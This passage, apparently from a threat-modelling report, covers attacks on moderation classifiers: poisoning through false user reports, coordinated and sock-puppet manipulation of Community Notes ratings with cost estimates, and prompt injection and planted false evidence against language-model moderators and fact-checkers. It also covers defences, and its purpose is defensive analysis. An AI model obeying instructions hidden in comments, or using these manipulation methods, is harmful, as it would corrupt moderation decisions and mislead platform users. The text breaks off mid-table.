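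By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the share of poisoned examples mattered in a different kind of attack, which made a model mention a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, more often. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as much effect as one of 4,000 and 6,000, and both were 40% poisoned.

The way SpamBayes scores words may explain the difference. If a word appears in both spam and legitimate mail, the attacker must change the balance between s and h, so ten times as much honest data requires ten times as many attack messages. But a backdoor trigger is like a word that appears only in the attacker's messages. Such a word has a raw score of 1 because no honest data offsets its link to spam, and the filter moves its score from neutral toward 1 as it processes more examples. If the neutral starting value of 0.5 counts as much as one message, ten attack messages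 raise the score to 0.95, whether the collection contains ten thousand messages or ten million.

By this reasoning, false reports against ordinary political posts would have less effect, because the training data would also contain many honestly labeled posts like them. A new slogan or a small community's hashtag would be more vulnerable, because a few dozen false labels might make up most of the training examples that contain it. None of these studies tested a moderation classifier trained on user reports, so this remains a hypothesis.

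The attack method also affects whether a platform notices the poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared attacks on classifiers that recognise images of handwritten digits and clothing. Flipping labels visibly reduced ordinary accuracy. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy on clean images of digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. A platform that watches only overall accuracy could therefore miss a backdoor.

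Training on reviewers' decisions instead of raw reports offers some protection against false reports. Suppose attackers report 1,000 harmless posts and reviewers wrongly uphold 3% of the reports. This produces 30 false labels and 970 correctly labeled examples of harmless posts that were reported. The correct labels help only if the platform also trains on posts that reviewers cleared. Using reviewers' decisions doesn't help against spam that contains a victim's name, because the spam labels are correct.

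### Weighting and limiting reporters

A platform can give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved correct. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) proposes an algorithm, Detective, that uses people's flags to find fake news while estimating how accurate each user's flags are. In the researchers' experiments, Detective remained robust even when most users were adversarial, because flags from a consistently wrong user are informative once the algorithm has estimated that user's accuracy. Methods that ignored users' records were prone to failure. The researchers had not yet deployed Detective on a real social network.

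A simple version gives each reporter a weight of

weight = (u + 1) / (n + 10)

where reviewers have checked n of the person's reports and upheld u. A new account has a weight of 0.1, and one with 45 of 50 reports upheld has a weight of 0.77. If the platform hides a post when the total weight reaches 5, an attacker needs 50 new accounts but only seven with that good record.

Attackers can build a record of accurate reports by reporting obvious spam, including spam they posted themselves. Letting an account age takes less work, so account age is weak evidence of honesty. Meta (2026) found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, and thought someone was probably storing them until they were old enough to use.

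Weighting reports also disadvantages some honest users. Someone who joins a platform to report being harassed starts with little influence. If reviewers often misunderstand a language, they will reject valid reports from its speakers, whose later reports will then count for less. A platform can limit this harm by using weights only to decide what to hide automatically and sending every credible report of serious danger to a reviewer.

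To limit the influence of repeat reporters, Bursztein recommends capping how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional example less weight. If a user's first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, then 1,000 reports count as about 7.5. This would have weakened an attack by one prolific account on Yahoo Answers, but a person with 1,000 accounts can file one full-weight report from each. The platform therefore also has to look for accounts that repeatedly report the same targets at the same time, and count each such group as one reporter. That would sometimes discount reports from real communities whose members independently object to the same abuse.

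Bursztein also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one and testing it on a fixed set of trusted examples before release. Nelson and colleagues tested individual messages in a similar way, removing any that made the filter noticeably worse when included in training. In a small test, this caught every message stuffed with dictionary words without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it couldn't recognise the focused attack. That attack harms messages the victim hasn't yet received, so existing examples may not reveal it. A platform could add posts by likely targets, such as activists and journalists, to its trusted examples.

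Bursztein advises against penalizing anyone directly in response to user feedback. The platform should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a platform to give users a reason when it removes or demotes their content or suspends their account for breaking the law or the platform's rules. The explanation must state whether the platform used automated tools and, where relevant, whether the decision followed a formal notice of illegal content. This would give a creator some of the information missing from the Ethiopian dispute, but it wouldn't reveal whether several notices came from the same group.

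Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge a decision through the platform's own complaint system. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so the platform can't rely on software alone. People whose notices are rejected can also complain, which protects honest reporters but gives malicious ones a second attempt.

Kayser-Bril's interviewees described Facebook's existing appeals process as illusory. A member of the European Parliament worried that the independent settlement bodies in the original proposal would favour people who could afford them. The final law requires those bodies to be free for users or charge only a nominal fee.

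Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices platforms must handle with priority. A national regulator grants the status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of platforms and submit accurate notices. The status gives some reporters more weight based on their institution, but only in the order of review, and the platform doesn't have to agree with their notices. If a trusted flagger submits many inaccurate notices, the platform must inform the regulator, which can investigate and revoke the status.

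Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily suspend service to users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and to temporarily stop processing notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must judge each case individually, considering the number and proportion of unfounded submissions, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intentions.

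These rules work better against a persistent individual than a coordinated group, because if ten accounts each submit one false notice, none has done so frequently. The provision on notices also applies to the formal procedure for illegal content. The groups that Kayser-Bril observed mostly used categories such as spam, impersonation and fake accounts, which platforms may handle as violations of their own rules. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20, 22 and 23 unless the European Commission has designated their platform as very large.

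## Attacks on crowd-rated fact-checks

Community Notes, the user-written fact-checks that Meta adopted in the United States, began on Twitter (now X) in 2021. An algorithm uses other users' ratings to classify each proposed note as helpful, not helpful, or in need of more ratings. Only notes classified as helpful appear below the post.

The algorithm is a content classifier for notes. It doesn't use the post's text as input, so authors can change its output by rewording a post only if the new wording changes how raters judge the note. All its inputs come from other users, or from sock puppets posing as them.

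Blocking an accurate note is a promotion attack because it helps the false post that the note would have corrected. Getting a misleading note published on an accurate post is a demotion attack, though the post may lose only credibility, since Meta's notes don't limit a post's reach.

### Who writes and rates the notes

X requires an account to be at least six months old and have a phone number from a trusted carrier to enter, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Meta sets the same minimum age and accepts two-factor authentication instead of a phone number, according to its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026. Meta counts an account's ratings only after it has submitted ten.

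R Street Institute (2026) found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of the Community Notes on X between September 2025 and March 2026. Their notes reached helpful status 18.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for notes written by people. Volunteers still have to rate the AI-written notes, so there may be fewer ratings for each note.

Ratings are already scarce. In data that X released in January 2025, 88.1% of 1.85 million notes were waiting for more ratings, and only 7.9% had helpful status. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours before publication, a figure from *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). A post gets most of its attention early, so an attacker can benefit from delaying a note without blocking it permanently.

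### Why a large majority can fail

X's algorithm uses matrix factorisation, a method that recommendation systems use to predict how someone will rate a film. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

An actual rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The terms are:

- μ, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful
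- i_u, how generous this rater is compared with others
- i_n, the note's helpfulness score, which largely decides whether it appears
- f_u, the rater's viewpoint, as a position on a scale with zero in the middle
- f_n, the note's leaning on the same scale

The term f_u × f_n raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm derives the scale from the division that best explains past ratings, without a predefined meaning. On X, this division usually corresponds to political orientation.

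The algorithm chooses all these values together to minimise

Σ [(actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f(f_u² + f_n²)]

The sum covers every rating. The λ terms penalise large values, with λ_i = 0.15 for a note's helpfulness score and λ_f = 0.03 for its leaning (Truong et al.). Because the first penalty is five times the second, the algorithm attributes one-sided support mostly to shared viewpoint. Researchers call this a bridging system because a note needs support from raters on both sides of the usual division.

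Suppose a contributor proposes a note on the false death notice, and 20 people rate it. They belong to two camps with viewpoints of −0.5 and +0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, μ and i_u are both fixed at 0.17, their average values on X, so all raters are equally generous.

| Ratings | Share "helpful" | Helpfulness score | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 from one camp, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.28 | No |
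| 18 "helpful" from one camp, 2 "not helpful" from the other | 90% | 0.19 | No |
| 9 of 10 "helpful" from one camp, 8 of 10 from the other | 85% | 0.44 | Yes |

The note with the smallest majority is the only one that passes. Another 100 "helpful" ratings from the first camp would raise the second note's score only from 0.19 to 0.25, but four from the opposing camp would raise it to 0.42. Fake accounts therefore help an attacker little if they all seem to share the supporters' viewpoint. The numbers would differ on X, whose live system penalises notes with few ratings more heavily than this formula does.

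### The current thresholds

The main threshold on X is a helpfulness score of 0.40. Truong and colleagues give a second basic condition, that the note's leaning must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Selvam and colleagues describe several exceptions and additions:

- The threshold rises to 0.50 if many raters attach a complaint such as unreliable sources.
- In some cases, a published note loses its status only when its score falls below 0.39.
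- A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- A score below −0.05 marks a note as not helpful.

X locks a note's status after two weeks. Meta also locks published notes after two weeks. It requires agreement between people who usually disagree, but its page gives no numerical threshold.

### Blocking an accurate note

Bridging makes it hard for one camp to publish a note alone, but less hard for one camp to block a note. In the example, two more "not helpful" ratings from the second camp would lower the balanced note's score from 0.44 to 0.38. The attackers don't need to simulate disagreement, so they can all be real people with the same viewpoint.

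Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* documents attempts to manipulate ratings of crowd-sourced fact-checks. One post falsely claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, then asked its followers to rate the note as not helpful, and after about 24 hours the note lost its status. The investigation found at least twenty other instances in which Shadow of Ezra or another channel urged subscribers to rate notes.

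The timing doesn't prove that the campaign removed the note. Published notes attract more ratings, and some lose their status without any organised effort. But the case shows that people try to influence ratings simply by asking publicly. An author with a large following can do this for their own post, and a stranger can do it for someone else's.

### How many bad raters the system can tolerate

Truong and colleagues tested what happens when hostile raters make up a larger share of all raters. Because nobody knows which real notes deserved publication or which real raters were honest, they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known characteristics. They generated about 1.84 million ratings, distributed in a pattern that matched X's data, then ran X's open-source algorithm and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

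The bad raters rated notes honestly when the notes didn't deserve publication. When a note did deserve it, they swapped their probabilities of rating it "helpful" and "not helpful". Indiscriminate bad raters did this to every deserving note, while coordinated ones did it only to deserving notes that leaned one way.

| | Indiscriminate bad raters | Coordinated bad raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters needed for breakdown | About 12% | About 20% |
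| Effect on helpful notes | None appear | None from the targeted side appear, and the other side is unaffected |
| What an observer could notice | Poor published notes, if someone checks their quality | Publication on the targeted side falls from about 20% of notes to 1% |

These thresholds assume that bad raters misbehave at every opportunity. If indiscriminate raters misbehaved only about 70% of the time, they had to make up more than 20% of all raters to cause the breakdown.

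At the breakdown point, every note that the algorithm published was unhelpful because the helpful notes had disappeared. The proportion of unhelpful notes that got through barely changed, and those were the algorithm's ordinary mistakes. The attack is therefore much better at protecting false posts from correction than at putting false corrections on accurate ones.

The breakdown is sudden because the algorithm filters out raters whose ratings match its decisions less than two thirds of the time. When there are few bad raters, they keep disagreeing with the decisions, and the filter removes almost all of them. Once there are enough of them to change the decisions, their ratings match, so they stay. When bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest. Turning the filter off made little difference to the results overall.

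Biases among honest raters made the attack easier. When these raters were polarised, or chose which notes to rate based on the notes' leaning, coordinated attackers needed to make up between 5% and 19% of all raters to suppress 90% of the helpful notes they targeted.

Truong and colleagues counted 1,153,498 raters in X's data up to June 2025, so even 5% would be about 58,000 accounts, and 12% would be about 138,000. An attacker might need fewer accounts if each one rated more notes than usual, but the simulation didn't test this because it gave bad raters the same range of activity as everyone else.

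The simulation also probably overstates the danger, for two reasons. It counted any note that met the two basic conditions as published, without applying X's additional checks. Its bad raters could recognise which notes deserved publication, whereas real partisans presumably misjudge some.

The system also worked poorly without an attack. It failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes in the baseline condition, according to one passage of the paper, but another passage puts the figure above 40% in every condition. In a smaller test with 2,000 raters and 2,000 notes, where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3%. A shortage of ratings seems to cause much of the problem, so more raters per note would reduce it.

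### Manufacturing agreement on one note

An attacker needs far fewer accounts to publish a particular note than to disable the system, provided the accounts appear to disagree with one another. Selvam and colleagues showed how an attacker could arrange this. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and the lead author once interned there.

The method works because the algorithm infers viewpoints entirely from ratings. One person can run some accounts that consistently rate notes the way a conservative would and others that rate them the way a progressive would, and the algorithm will assign them opposing positions. The attacker first builds these rating histories on existing notes. All the accounts then rate the target note as helpful, which the algorithm counts as agreement between people with opposing views.

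In the first step, the attacker has to predict how the algorithm will place a new note, because X publishes ratings after a 48-hour delay. The researchers trained a small model to do this from the note's text. They then simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes, with target viewpoints spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The accounts ended up between −0.4 and 0.4, which covers both camps but not their most extreme members.

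For the second step, the researchers used X's published data from January 2025. They took notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to pass 0.40. The table gives the percentage of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings.

| Notes with a helpfulness score below | Attackers' viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
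| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper reports, as its main finding, that attackers could publish 10.7% of "lower quality" notes with fewer than ten ratings. This figure assumes that the attackers' accounts can reach the full range of viewpoints found among real users. It drops to 7.0% for the range that the simulated accounts actually reached.

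"Lower quality" here means a score below the median, not that anyone judged the note false. The notes that are easy to publish are mostly ones that honest raters already found fairly helpful. Notes that most people had clearly rejected were almost impossible to publish with so few ratings. A competent attacker would therefore write something plausible and only slightly misleading, then add the helpful ratings it still needed.

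Selvam and colleagues estimate that attacking one note costs $30.50: $30 for ten phone numbers and 50 cents for the labour of ten ratings. This excludes the labour of building the accounts' rating histories. At the paper's rate of five cents per rating, 100 ratings on each of ten accounts would add $50. The total of $80.50 is still small, and the attacker can reuse the accounts.

The same method can remove a published note. Many notes would fall below 0.40 after a few hostile ratings, though the paper shows this only in a chart.

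### When "not helpful" raises the score

The calculations also revealed an odd property of the formula. A "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score.

In one example, a note has 20 "helpful" ratings, all from raters at +0.5, and a score of 0.28. If a rater at +1, an extreme member of the same camp, then rates it "not helpful", its score rises to 0.42. A "helpful" rating from the same person would have raised it only to 0.31. The algorithm had attributed the support to shared viewpoint, but a rater with a more extreme version of that viewpoint should have liked the note even more. The "not helpful" rating weakens that explanation, so the algorithm attributes more of the support to the note itself.

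X requires four "helpful" ratings from each side, which would still block this note. The requirement is weaker against manufactured agreement, because coordinated accounts on both sides can supply the ratings.

### X's population-sample filter

Both kinds of attack on a single note depend on people being able to choose which notes they rate. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. Selvam and colleagues used these requested ratings to build a defence, the population-sample filter, which X has deployed. The filter recalculates a note's score using only the ratings that X requested. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't show the note as helpful.

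An attacker with ten accounts can use all ten to rate a target note, but can't make X select them for a sample of raters. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, the attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to have ten in the sample. This hundredfold increase is calculated from the paper's cost model, not measured on the filter in use.

The filter can only withhold notes, so it can't restore an accurate one that a Telegram campaign has pushed below the threshold. It also offers little protection against the large groups that Truong and colleagues simulated, because if 20% of raters are hostile, about 20% of a random sample will be too.

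The 10.7% figure is calculated without X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and asks for more ratings if a note then scores too low. These checks should matter most when an attacker reuses the same accounts on many notes. The calculations also assumed that nobody else responded, so a manipulated note might not stay up for long once publication attracts raters who can vote it down.

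Meta also lets a post's author request another review of a misleading note, though the author can't delete it. The note stays visible during the review and disappears if different contributors agree that it isn't helpful.

Selvam and colleagues ran all their tests offline and did not manipulate any notes on X. They say they wanted to fix the weakness before anyone exploited it, and they report no real case of manufactured agreement. The documented campaigns used the cruder method of asking followers to vote.

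### Whether publishing the code and data helps attackers

X publishes the algorithm and its data so that anyone can audit them. This gives an attacker nearly white-box access, which is rare for a classifier on a large platform. The attacker can run the code on the published ratings, estimate every rater's viewpoint, and calculate how many ratings a note needs. The 48-hour delay in the data makes this less precise for new notes, but the prediction model worked well enough without current data.

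Outsiders have also used X's public code and data to find faults. Truong and colleagues had no special access to X and could still run its algorithm under attack. In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), one submission to the board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, says its analysis was possible only because X shares its code and data. It also credits public criticism of slow notes with leading X to test a new scoring method in November 2025. Research on the public data also produced the population-sample filter.

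Secrecy would do little against the attacks people have attempted, because the organizers of a Telegram channel can tell followers how to vote without knowing the algorithm. It would make manufactured agreement harder, but not impossible, since the general design is public and an attacker could train a surrogate model on data that X has already released. Secrecy also hinders outside scrutiny. Truong and colleagues could not test Meta's system because Meta gave outsiders neither its data nor its algorithm, and in September 2026 Meta said only that it was still working out how best to share such information. Without the ratings, outside researchers could not check that system for manufactured agreement.

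## Comments, threads and web pages read by language-model moderators

A comment that a language model reads can contain any text, including false evidence about the post or instructions for labeling it, whereas a Community Notes rating can take only three values.

### How the rules and the replies share one input

A platform can use a language model as a content classifier without training it on labelled posts. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a method in which the platform puts its written policy into the prompt, the text the model receives, and asks the model to apply that policy to a post. Staff can then change the rules by editing the policy text in the prompt.

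The model may also need context. A reply that reads "you deserve this" could be a congratulation or a taunt, and only the rest of the thread shows which. If the platform supplies the thread and some web pages, the system joins everything into one text:

decision = M(policy ⊕ post ⊕ replies ⊕ retrieved pages)

Here M is the language model and ⊕ joins pieces of text. The model splits the joined text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the tokens that come next. The platform uses that prediction, for example "allow" or "remove", as its decision.

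dEFEND had a separate place in its formula for comments, but a language model has none. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, trace prompt injection to this design. The model receives trusted instructions and outside text as one stream of tokens, and has no built-in mechanism for telling them apart.

A model's explanation may not reveal that a reply changed its decision. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) first prompts the model for a decision, then prompts it again for a short explanation, exact quotations from the policy, and the part of the post that triggered the decision. If a platform added replies to the input but kept the wording of the second prompt, the model could give a plausible reason from the post even when a reply had changed the decision.

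### False evidence and hidden instructions

Suppose the actor really has died, and a hostile reader wants the model to label a newspaper's accurate report as false. The reader can invent evidence, such as a new video of the actor, or tell the model directly which label to choose. The second method is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads as data, and the model follows them.

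| | False evidence | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What the comment contains | A claim that the actor appeared in a video today | An order to label the report false |
| What goes wrong | The model gives weight to a relevant but untrue statement | The model treats a reader's text as if the platform had written it |
| Would a human moderator make the same mistake? | Quite possibly | Almost certainly not |
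| Effect of removing all instructions | None | Stops the attack |

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) lists prompt injection among the known ways to get around prompt-based moderation. But even a model that ignored every instruction outside the policy would still use the claim about the video, because the platform supplied the comments as information from readers. In tests by Tong and colleagues, the hostile comments that misled Qwen2.5-32B argued about the news without giving the model instructions.

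Some attacks fall between the two. One method asserts that many sources are out of date and that the latest data refute the claim. This assertion changes how the model weighs the other evidence, but it is phrased as a statement, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss it.

An original author can also promote their own post by hiding an instruction in it.

### Poisoned evidence for automated fact-checkers

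The most direct tests concern automated fact-checkers, which search for evidence and have a language model judge whether it supports or refutes a claim. In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. Two of them, DEFAME and InFact, break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each, while the third, a simpler system, searches once for the whole claim.

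The claims came from a collection judged by professional fact-checkers. Each claim had its own store of evidence from Google Search, with 823 items on average. For each system, the researchers kept only the 265 to 274 claims that it had classified correctly, then added false items of up to 30 words to the evidence. An attack succeeded if it changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

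Fact2Fiction uses a language model to guess which questions the fact-checker will ask, and writes false evidence for each one. It also reads the fact-checker's explanation of its original verdict, so that the false evidence can contradict those reasons. He and colleagues compared it with PoisonedRAG, an earlier method that aims all its false evidence at the main claim. These are the attack success rates when the attacker added 1% to the store, or about eight items per claim:

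| What the attacker added | DEFAME | InFact | Simple system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim itself, or a statement that a true claim is false | 17.8% | 14.6% | 24.2% |
| Instructions to give a certain verdict | 19.3% | 16.1% | 34.7% |
| False evidence, PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 35.8% | 42.4% |
| False evidence, Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

On DEFAME and InFact, instructions succeeded only 1.5 percentage points more often than bare assertions. Both rates were low, and they may include verdicts that would have changed anyway, because the models ran with some randomness and the comparison has no repeat run without an attack. False evidence worked far better, so removing every instruction from the evidence would not have stopped the more effective attack.

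Adding more instructions hardly helped the attacker. When the attacker added 8% to the store, instructions succeeded 21.2% of the time on DEFAME and 13.9% on InFact, compared with 63.6% and 59.9% for Fact2Fiction.

The 1% figure understates the attack. A fact-checker reads only the items that best match its searches, and the attacker had written the false items to match. They made up 65% of what DEFAME retrieved and 25% of what InFact retrieved. A platform therefore needs to know what share of the retrieved text an attacker can supply, because the attacker's share of the whole web is a poor guide to it.

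The fact-checker's explanations mainly helped attackers who could plant only a few items. With eight items per claim, attacks on InFact succeeded 46.0% of the time when the attacker used the explanation to decide which questions mattered most, and 33.6% when the attacker spread the items evenly. With about 66 items, the rates were 59.9% and 56.9%. Withholding explanations would therefore do little against an attacker who can plant many items, and honest users need them to challenge a wrong decision.

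### When genuine evidence is also present

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a few false passages could override genuine evidence that the model reads at the same time. They tested 11 language models as fact-checkers on 100 claims from each of four collections, which covered general knowledge, health, science and climate. The attacker added one to five false passages per claim. In the harder version, the fact-checker read the ten passages that best matched the claim, so at least half were genuine.

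The attacker's language model drafts a passage and tries it on a surrogate fact-checker, alongside real web passages that contradict it. If the surrogate's verdict doesn't change, the model revises the passage and tries again. In a test, successful passages cost an average of 1.3 cents each.

With GPT-4o as the fact-checker, one false passage reversed 44% of verdicts on general-knowledge claims, and five passages reversed 63%. Injected instructions reversed only 4% to 8%. Almost no verdicts should reverse without an attack, because Wu and colleagues turned off the model's randomness and counted an attack as successful when the model reversed its own earlier verdict.

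Instructions worked better against other models. A single instruction reversed 39% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on the same collection, although five instructions reversed only 14%. False passages reversed more of its verdicts, 58% with one passage and 73% with five.

Wu and colleagues also report an average success rate of 86%, but this seems to come from an easier test in which the attacker added five passages and the fact-checker read only five, so false passages could crowd out all the genuine ones.

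Both teams inserted the false text directly into the evidence store. A real attacker would have to publish it on a page that a search engine indexes and ranks highly. As with shares, the original author has an advantage, because they can prepare supporting pages before posting a hoax. A stranger who wants to discredit a newspaper's accurate report usually has to compete with other newspapers that confirm it.

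A commenter doesn't face this obstacle if the platform passes replies directly to the model, because the comment enters the model's input as soon as the system reads the thread.

### Instructions planted on real websites

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further databases for instructions aimed at language models. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in non-rendered HTML and related data, such as headers and metadata, which people don't see when they open a page.

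In the main web collection, website operators had placed 80.6% of these instructions themselves, often to stop automated systems from copying their content. Only 1.8% came from user interactions such as forum comments. But the collection may underrepresent social media feeds and pages behind a login, so the 1.8% figure doesn't show how often people put such instructions in comments on platforms.

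The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions. When the models received plain text, small ones followed the instruction in 8.0% of runs and larger or commercial ones in 2.4% to 3.4%. When they received the page's HTML, all models together followed it in an average of 1.1% of runs. HTML gives a model clues that text is hidden, but a comment on a platform would probably reach a moderator as plain text.

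Even the 8% could be too low for that situation, because converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and metadata. If some of the 100 instructions were in those places, the models never received them in the plain-text test. In six cases, a model pointed out the instruction and followed it anyway.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied chatbots that answer customers' questions on websites. They tested 17 plugins, ready-made software for adding such a chatbot, and found that 15 collected text from the site without separating the owner's words from those of customers. The team then chose 100 online shops at random and asked their chatbots about specific customer reviews. Of the 36 shops that displayed reviews, 13 had a chatbot that repeated details from one.

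Neither study tested moderation systems, and Khodayari and colleagues tested only summaries. Kaya and colleagues did not plant anything on the real shops, so their 13% figure is how often customers' text reached a chatbot, not how often an attack worked.

The low compliance rates on web pages are also weak evidence of safety, because many of the instructions were crude. The most common type was a demand for a series of random numbers, which has nothing to do with summarising a page. A hostile commenter would ask for a label that the moderator gives every day. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*) tested instructions that fitted the task of a GPT-5-based assistant that recommended one of several options. Text supplied by the provider of one option raised the share of simulated users who accepted that option by 34 to 77 percentage points, depending on the environment.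 These figures measure simulated users' choices and can't predict a moderator's error rate, but they show that instructions can have a large effect when they resemble the model's normal work.

A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 in which third-party comments contained instructions to a language model enforcing a platform's rules. In the closest test, Tong and colleagues gave misleading comments to fake-news detectors. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, surveyed research up to June 2026 and found comparatively little work on language models as the vulnerable part of a detection system.

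### Filtering and marking outside text

The simplest defence is to delete comments that contain typical injection phrases, but people also use those phrases when they discuss the attack. In the main web collection, Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 matches for their list of phrases, but confirmed only 12,075 as instructions to a model. The others included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

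A platform that detects an instruction to its moderation model in a comment should not penalize the post for it. Otherwise, a rival could plant an obvious instruction under a victim's post to get the post penalized, just as a seller could plant obvious fake reviews on a competitor's product.

Another defence is to mark where each passage came from. Many language models take input as messages with assigned roles, such as "system" for the developer's rules and "tool" for outside material, and developers train them to give system messages priority. Kaya and colleagues found that seven plugins undermined this defence by putting text from web pages into system messages. In their experiments, injected text triggered unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when a plugin failed to keep the roles separate, and in 0% to 25% when it kept them separate. A platform that pasted comments into the same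 message as its policy would create the same weakness.

Structured input separates trusted instructions from outside data more strictly. StruQ reserves special markers for the beginning and end of outside data, and deletes any copies of them from the data so that an attacker can't fake a boundary. It also trains the model to ignore instructions between the markers. SecAlign uses similar markers but trains the model on pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer the one that follows the trusted instruction.

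Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) report in *May I have your Attention?* that both systems reduced the success of handwritten attacks to nearly zero. They then broke both with an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat these defences. It searches for short strings that raise the model's attention to the injected instruction. Attention is the set of internal weights that determines how much each token affects the others. Against SecAlign, the attack succeeded 75% of the time on a Mistral model and 57% on Llama 3. The highest success rate against either defence was 80%, when the attacker could add longer strings.

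This was a white-box attack, and the attacker also knew the model's entire input. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. A commenter can read the post and earlier replies, but normally not the platform's prompt. But the commenter would be closer to a white-box attacker if the platform used an unmodified, publicly available model.

Ahmed and colleagues combined several defences for chatbots. Their system screens users' messages, ranks each piece of text by its source and checks the model's answer before anyone sees it. It cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single defence cut it to 38.6%. But if an attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would still be 70%. The system also wrongly blocked 4.8% of harmless inputs. At that rate, a platform would block 48,000 of every million harmless comments.

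All these defences tell the model whose instructions to follow. They don't tell it whose statements are true.

### Reading the post and its context separately

A platform can also keep comments away from the model that makes the decision. That model reads the post and the policy, while a second, quarantined model reads only the comments and must choose its answer from a short list, such as "readers dispute the claim", "readers confirm it" or "no relevant evidence". An instruction hidden in a comment can still make the quarantined model choose the wrong answer, but it can't pass any text to the deciding model.

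False evidence gets through more easily. If a commenter invents a video of the dead actor, the quarantined model is correct to answer "readers dispute the claim."

Wu and colleagues had a language model assess each passage separately and then took a majority vote. This often made the attack more successful. Suppose a fact-checker retrieves ten passages about a true claim. Three false ones contradict it, two genuine ones support it, and five don't address it. The attacker wins the vote three to two, but a model that read all ten together might have noticed that the genuine passages were more specific.

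Because an attacker's passages often resemble one another, He and colleagues tried grouping similar passages and discarding tight clusters before assessing the evidence. This worked better but didn't stop the attack, reducing Fact2Fiction's success rate from 42.4% to 26.0% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 26.6% on InFact. The filter could also remove accurate coverage, since genuine reports can be very similar, for example when many newspapers print the same agency story.

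Detecting false passages by their wording doesn't look promising. A fake-news classifier labeled nearly all of Wu and colleagues' false passages as real, and measures of how natural the text sounded couldn't separate them from genuine ones.

Checking where a passage was published might work better, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it. One of their false passages was attributed to Reuters, and a fact-checker given the page's real address might have rejected it. Comments are harder to check this way because the platform knows which account wrote a comment, but the account doesn't show whether the person was at the theatre.

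## The threat-model questions, answered for an author and for a commenter

Threat modelling means working out how people could misuse a system, ideally before anyone does. Adam Shostack, a security engineer who wrote a widely used textbook on it, organises the work around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? For a content classifier, answering the first question means listing the inputs and everyone who can write to them. The answer to the second depends on whether the attacker wrote the item or only commented on it.

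### What a standard taxonomy covers

A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) helps answer "what can go wrong". It sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Someone attacking a system that makes predictions may want to violate its integrity (make it produce the predictions the attacker wants), break its availability (keep others from using it), or compromise its privacy (extract information about the model or its training data). Promotion and demotion attacks both violate integrity. Flooding reviewers with false reports comes closest to an availability attack.

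NIST also lists six capabilities. The table applies them to someone who publishes a news article and someone who comments on it.

| Capability | Publisher | Commenter |
|---|---|---|
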